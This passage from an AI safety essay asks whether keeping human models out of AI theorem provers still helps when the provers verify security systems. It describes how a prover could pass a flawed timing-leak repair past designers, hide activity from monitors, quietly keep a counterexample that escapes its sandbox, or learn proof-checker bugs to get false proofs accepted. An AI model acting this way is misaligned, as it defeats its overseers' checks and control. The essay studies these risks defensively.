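A counterexample to a security property may be a working attack, so developers could send it to the designers and erase it from the prover's memory when the session ends. This would keep the prover from accumulating attacks, but it would still find each one and could use it until then. The designers would also need to store the counterexamples securely.

Some systems use counterexamples to find proofs. For example, *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes an Isabelle system that uses them to repair failed proofs. Under a strict version of the measure, the prover could not make such repairs, and people would have to work out why each proof failed. Under a milder version, the prover could use counterexamples to its own intermediate steps, but would have to stop if it found a counterexample to the security property itself.

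A separate program without AI, such as a model checker, could also search and report to the prover only that a goal is false. In the delete example, though, even that would be enough, because the goal h = h′ already names the two values that have to differ.

Once people have fixed the design, the prover needs the new specification, and it may be able to infer the flaw from the repair. For example, a prover that had forgotten seL4's deletion channel could rediscover it in its next session from the assumption about spare capabilities that closes the channel.

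## Which purposes of the restriction survive

A prover that works on security will encounter capability bounds and sometimes find attacks, whatever its developers filter out or rename. They can much more easily keep models of particular people from it. Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for avoiding human models don't all depend on the same kind of knowledge, so the restriction may do nothing for one purpose and still serve another.

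### Making bad work look good

*Thoughts on Human Models* illustrates the problem of audits with the example of an AI system that designs a transit network for a city. The developers run it on invented data, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. A design that looks sensible probably is if the system has no model of people, but if it has one, the developers have to worry that it found a design they would approve of instead of one that would work.

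Suppose, for illustration, that for every ten good designs, a system produces one bad design that people would also approve. When people approve a design, they are right 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. If a model of people makes the system ten times as likely to produce the bad design, they are right only half the time.

A prover's proofs are checked by a program, which has no preferences to appeal to. But people judge the work around the proof, such as a proposed repair, a new assumption or a report that some lemma is too hard to prove. In the two-bit system, for example, the delete call revealed to the visitor whether the owner held a token. A prover might propose that the call always report 0 but take longer when it has to destroy the object. The repaired system has a valid proof because the model has no clock, but on a real machine the visitor can still learn the secret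 by timing the call.

To do this deliberately, the prover would have to know that real machines take time and that the model leaves time out. These facts about machines are enough to get the bad repair past the checker. To get it past the designer, the prover would also have to predict whether she will think of timing, as the seL4 verifiers did when they listed it among their exclusions. A prover without a model of the designer can only gamble that she won't, so the restriction still does some good here.

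Poor work can also pass by accident. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that the success rates researchers report for AI provers mix up whether the proof is faithful, whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and whether the problem is vacuous. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is vacuous, for example, because anything follows from a contradiction. A prover allowed to add assumptions could accidentally introduce a contradiction without knowing anything about its readers.

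Avoiding human models doesn't make audits fully independent either. If developers reject suspicious work and then fix the prover, they gradually select for provers whose faults they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the one inside a system that models its judges, because it acts less often.

### Breaking into machines without deceiving anyone

*Thoughts on Human Models* lists hacking, hiding activity and manipulating people together, and claims that a psychological model makes all of them much easier. For a prover, such a model would not help equally with all three.

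A psychological model helps a hacker guess which mistakes a programmer made, which is useful when the hacker can't see the program. A prover that has the full specification can look for the mistakes directly. FDR found the attack on Needham-Schroeder without any information about people. Keeping a capable prover ignorant of people therefore does little to stop it from finding ways into the systems it verifies.

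Preventing manipulation, however, is a purpose of the restriction that survives security work almost intact, unless the specifications describe people in realistic detail. Neither a capability bound nor an attack on a kernel helps a prover predict what its operator will believe, or which argument would persuade her to connect it to the internet.

The restriction only partly prevents a system from hiding its activity. To hide from a monitoring program, the system has to know what the program records. To hide from a person who reads those records, it has to either know what she would find suspicious or leave records that look ordinary. Imitating ordinary records takes little psychology, much as a simulator in a cryptographic proof can imitate messages without imitating anyone's thinking.

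The essay adds that modeling people is "very close" to manipulating them in the space of possible designs. By February 2021, when Garrabrant recorded a conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, he had a clearer idea of what "close" meant. He cared mainly about whether people inspecting a system could tell if it was modeling people or manipulating them. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious work, they might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that was manipulating its overseer from one modeling people for a legitimate purpose.

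Garrabrant and Shah didn't discuss security proofs, but the same difficulty arises there. A prover looking for a leak to report reasons in much the same way as one looking for a leak to use. Inspectors could treat any thought about a person as a warning sign, but not any thought about a leak, because the prover's job is to think about leaks. So Garrabrant's best argument for the restriction applies to manipulation but not to break-ins.

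### Wrong values and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate incorrectly encoded values with the toy example of a flipped sign, which would make a system pursue the opposite of its objective. A prover with a flipped sign might look for violations of a security property instead of proofs, which would be bad for whoever relies on the kernel. But a policy graph shows only which component may affect which, and contains nothing about what people value or fear.

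In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) wants designers to keep far away from any AI design that could lead to an outcome worse than death. An AI that contained an exact representation of human values would be too close, because an error could make it pursue whatever people value least. He doesn't ask for the same distance from ordinary catastrophes, since he thinks any AI powerful enough to be really useful is unavoidably near something destructive. A prover that knows attacks is near only ordinary catastrophes. It may be a few changes away from a tool for breaking into computers, but it has no way to pick out a fate that people would consider worse than death.

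The argument about threats also survives, because a capability bound doesn't make a prover care about anything an outsider could threaten. Even a specification with payoffs describes only what the attacker wants. Kumar and Garrabrant trace the danger of threats to inadequate security, which a prover could help fix in other systems. An outsider might still try to steal the counterexamples the prover has found, but that is an ordinary file-security problem.

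### Simulated people and unexpected agents

The attackers in the proofs described earlier are unspecified functions, relays and programs that follow a tree. Nobody has reason to think that mistreating one would be morally wrong. The small attackers with beliefs or payoffs are no more troubling, since one applies Bayes' rule to three passwords and another compares v with 3c. Mind crime would become a concern if a prover simulated realistic people to see how they respond, but no proof so far has required this.

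For a wider ban on modeling minds, Arbital calls for a test that certifies that a computation isn't a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and every subprogram it might create, withstand attempts to find loopholes, and still allow enough harmless computations to be useful. Developers can see that a relay isn't a person without such a test, but it would be much harder to classify what a large prover does inside its own network while it searches.

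It is less clear whether the restriction still guards against unexpected agents. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that predicting what a goal-directed reasoner will do can turn into a search through a space that contains other goal-directed reasoners. A proof about an arbitrary attacker avoids that search because it doesn't require finding the best attacker. A search for a counterexample may not avoid it. A counterexample that is a short list of messages is too short to contain an agent. But if a prover searches very large programs for one that wins a security game against any defence, it may well find one that plans.

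This would be a new way for the danger to arise, since it doesn't require the prover to model a human. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the size of the attackers that the prover may consider, but the prover would then miss complicated attacks. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human models add only slightly to the risk of unexpected agents, so the restriction loses little of its value if it gives less protection here.

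### Whether the restriction is empty for provers

Critics of the restriction can argue that it is pointless for provers because knowledge of attacks is enough for serious harm, since some attacks need nobody's cooperation. A capable prover can also infer that adversaries exist, since designers wouldn't work so hard to block a flow that nobody would exploit. An audience member at the 2021 conversation went further, suggesting that an AI that reasons about agents in general might attack whoever was simulating its sandbox without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general is scary, though less so than thinking about humans. Shah thought that anyone who wants to exclude the reasoning behind a planned betrayal should probably exclude reasoning about agency in general too.

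One reply is that a prover can know somebody exists and still know little about what they will do. The success of a harmful plan with several steps depends on how soon the operators notice and how they respond. If they have a 10% chance of noticing each of ten steps, they will notice at least one about 65% of the time. A prover that knew their habits could act when they were less likely to notice. This reply doesn't apply to an attack that does all its damage in one step, but the restriction was never much of a defence against such attacks, which isolation and ordinary computer security have to deal with.

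The opposite argument is that capability bounds don't predict anyone's behavior. The proofs don't depend on what any attacker wants, so on this view a prover could verify kernels for years without learning anything about people.

That is plausible for finished proofs of general theorems. It is less plausible for particular policies and for training on thousands of human-written examples, where patterns in what designers do may accumulate. Shah had a more basic doubt about how long ignorance would last. He accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would have trouble betraying them without knowing about them. But a much more capable system with its own goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It might also learn very fast.

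A prover that only receives theorems and returns proofs can learn little about minds. If it gained access to a library or a mail server, it could learn about them quickly. The restriction therefore depends on the prover's isolation, so security proofs matter a great deal if they concern the system that isolates it.

### A prover that verifies its own sandbox

Developers who run a prover in a sandbox, which is software that limits what the prover can read, change and send, will want a proof that the sandbox works. The prover itself is an obvious candidate to find one. The attacker in that theorem is any program inside the sandbox, including the prover, so the bound on the attacker's capabilities also lists the prover's own powers. The theorem's assumptions show what nobody has proved safe, and a counterexample may be a way out of the sandbox.

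In Yudkowsky's dialogue about a question-answering AI, one speaker would seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, run the AI inside three layers of simulation, and tell it nothing about the hardware or the layers. She expects that the AI then couldn't connect anything it controls with the radio signal that leaves the chamber. A prover that verified those layers would have to read the details she wants to withhold.

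The prover's knowledge of machines now covers the systems that supervise it, so keeping it ignorant of people gives almost no protection. It could get past a faulty sandbox without fooling the operators.

If a sound checker accepts the proof, the developers can trust it as far as they trust the formal model of the system, whoever found the proof. If the prover finds a counterexample instead, it can report that it is stuck, and the developers can't tell whether the goal is false or just hard. The checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't reveal a counterexample the prover withholds. If the developers run the prover anyway while they wait for a proof, they are relying on a sandbox that it may have found a way to escape.

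They can avoid most of this by having people, conventional tools or a different prover verify the sandbox before the first prover runs in it. They can also keep the sandbox's specification from the prover that will run in it. That is harder if the sandbox runs on seL4, because the public seL4 proofs are an obvious choice of training data. Two provers could verify each other's sandboxes, but each would then have information about the weaknesses of the other's sandbox, and the arrangement would fail if the provers found a way to communicate.

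The proof checker raises a similar problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that somebody working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. An attacker would have needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible, and the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs was safe. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference announced the fix for the more serious bug described earlier. That bug worked even against the recommended method. Lean's maintainers learned of both bugs and fixed them. Still, these bugs are facts about a program, and a prover could in principle learn them without modeling a person.

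Training could make this worse, because developers who reward a prover for every accepted proof also reward false proofs that a bug in the checker lets through. Kumar and Garrabrant compare human modeling to studying past tests instead of the material, which raises a student's score more than her knowledge. A prover that learns its checker's quirks does the same thing without a human examiner. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for independent audits also applies here, but the knowledge to withhold from the prover is knowledge of the checker.

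Developers could therefore train the prover with one checker and keep a second, independently written one for the final audit. The second checker catches tricks that work only on the first. But if developers retrain the prover every time the second checker rejects a proof, that checker's verdicts gradually become part of the training, and they will need a third checker for the audit.

### Very well or not at all

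*Thoughts on Human Models* claims that human modeling is important to do very well if it is a good idea and best avoided entirely if it is a bad one. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should probably make this yes-or-no choice early. Read strictly, this would rule out every prover, because they also concede that even abstract puzzles carry a little information about the people who set them.

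Elsewhere in the essay they treat human modeling as a matter of degree. They want the mutual information between an AI system's knowledge and human preferences to be low. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and a low value need not be zero. In the 2021 conversation, Shah wanted to rate systems from 0 to 10 on how much they model humans, and thought the rating depends mostly on the system's task.

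Mutual information also counts too much. An audience member objected that people and the AI share some knowledge simply because they live in the same world, and he proposed measuring what remains after allowing for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant mutual information as the test, and that the right concept might not exist yet. A prover and a programmer, for example, may both know that a memory page has 4,096 bytes, so their knowledge overlaps, but somebody who already has the processor's manual learns nothing about the programmer from the prover's knowledge of page sizes. The proposed measure would exclude much of what a kernel specification appears to reveal about people, but it would still count an unusual policy that reflects one organisation's fears.

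The benefit falls faster for some purposes than for others. With the transit designs, a leak that doubled the chance of a convincing bad design would reduce the share of approved designs that are good from 91% to 83%, which is a real loss but leaves most of the benefit. Now suppose a manipulation plan works only if a person reacts as predicted ten times in a row, with two possible reactions each time.

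| Chance of predicting each reaction | Chance of predicting all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A prover that learned enough to predict each reaction slightly better than chance would still almost always fail to manipulate someone if it had to predict many independent reactions. Real reactions aren't independent, and a manipulator can adjust after each one, so manipulation would succeed more often than this suggests. A single fact can also be enough to cause harm, such as someone's actual password in a specification.

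The all-or-nothing claim makes more sense for values. A system that pursues a nearly correct version of what people want could do terrible things that a puzzle solver would never think of, while a system that has their values exactly right might be very good for them. Nearly correct values may therefore be worse than either no human values or exactly correct ones. But the traces of people in a security specification don't give a prover values to pursue, so they don't create this danger.

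Arbital's behaviorist genie is a deliberate compromise that permits approved models of minds. Its designers might even allow a better model of what the programmers intend, provided that it isn't good enough to let the genie manipulate them. One possible design would detect any problem that might require modeling a mind and send it to the approved class of models. For a prover, that class could include payoff formulas and Tamarin's models of fallible users, but nothing more detailed. This seems to suit security work better than a total ban.

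A total ban is easier to check than a partial one. If inspectors find any thought about a human in a prover that is supposed to have none, they know something has gone wrong. Once developers allow a few such thoughts, inspectors have to judge each one, and Garrabrant doubts that they could. A small leak therefore does more harm by making inspection harder than by informing the prover.

### Giving up oversight of the prover's reasoning

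Much of the 2021 conversation was about a drawback of keeping human models out. Many plans for safe AI have people evaluate how a system reasons, not only what it produces, and use their judgments to train it. Garrabrant argued that this feedback gives the system a lot of information about people, even when the task is physics. Shah accepted the point, which he said he hadn't appreciated before. He guessed, using a number he admitted was made up, that feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold. He thought it would add about 1% to a system that works in sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve a lot of information about people.

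Provers can do without this feedback more easily than most systems, because a proof checker can supply the training signal. But then nobody would be teaching the prover how to reason. Garrabrant acknowledged a separate danger, that if developers have to search blindly for a system that reasons well, in a process something like evolution, they may get one whose thinking is alien and hard to understand. He didn't claim to know which danger is greater. He wasn't satisfied with either kind of system, so he wanted researchers to work on both.

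Shah was more hopeful about human oversight and thought a plan built on it was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided human models. But he favored steering AI towards tasks like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which is close to what a restricted prover would do in practice.

Developers might keep some oversight by reading a prover's reasoning without training on what they find. Their reactions then wouldn't directly affect its weights, although discarding the provers they dislike would still select for reasoning that looks innocent to them. They would lose little by not reading the reasoning behind a routine lemma, because the checker's result is all they need. They would lose much more when a prover reports that it can't verify a sandbox, because no checker can determine whether the prover has found a way out, and its reasoning may be the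 only place where the answer appears.
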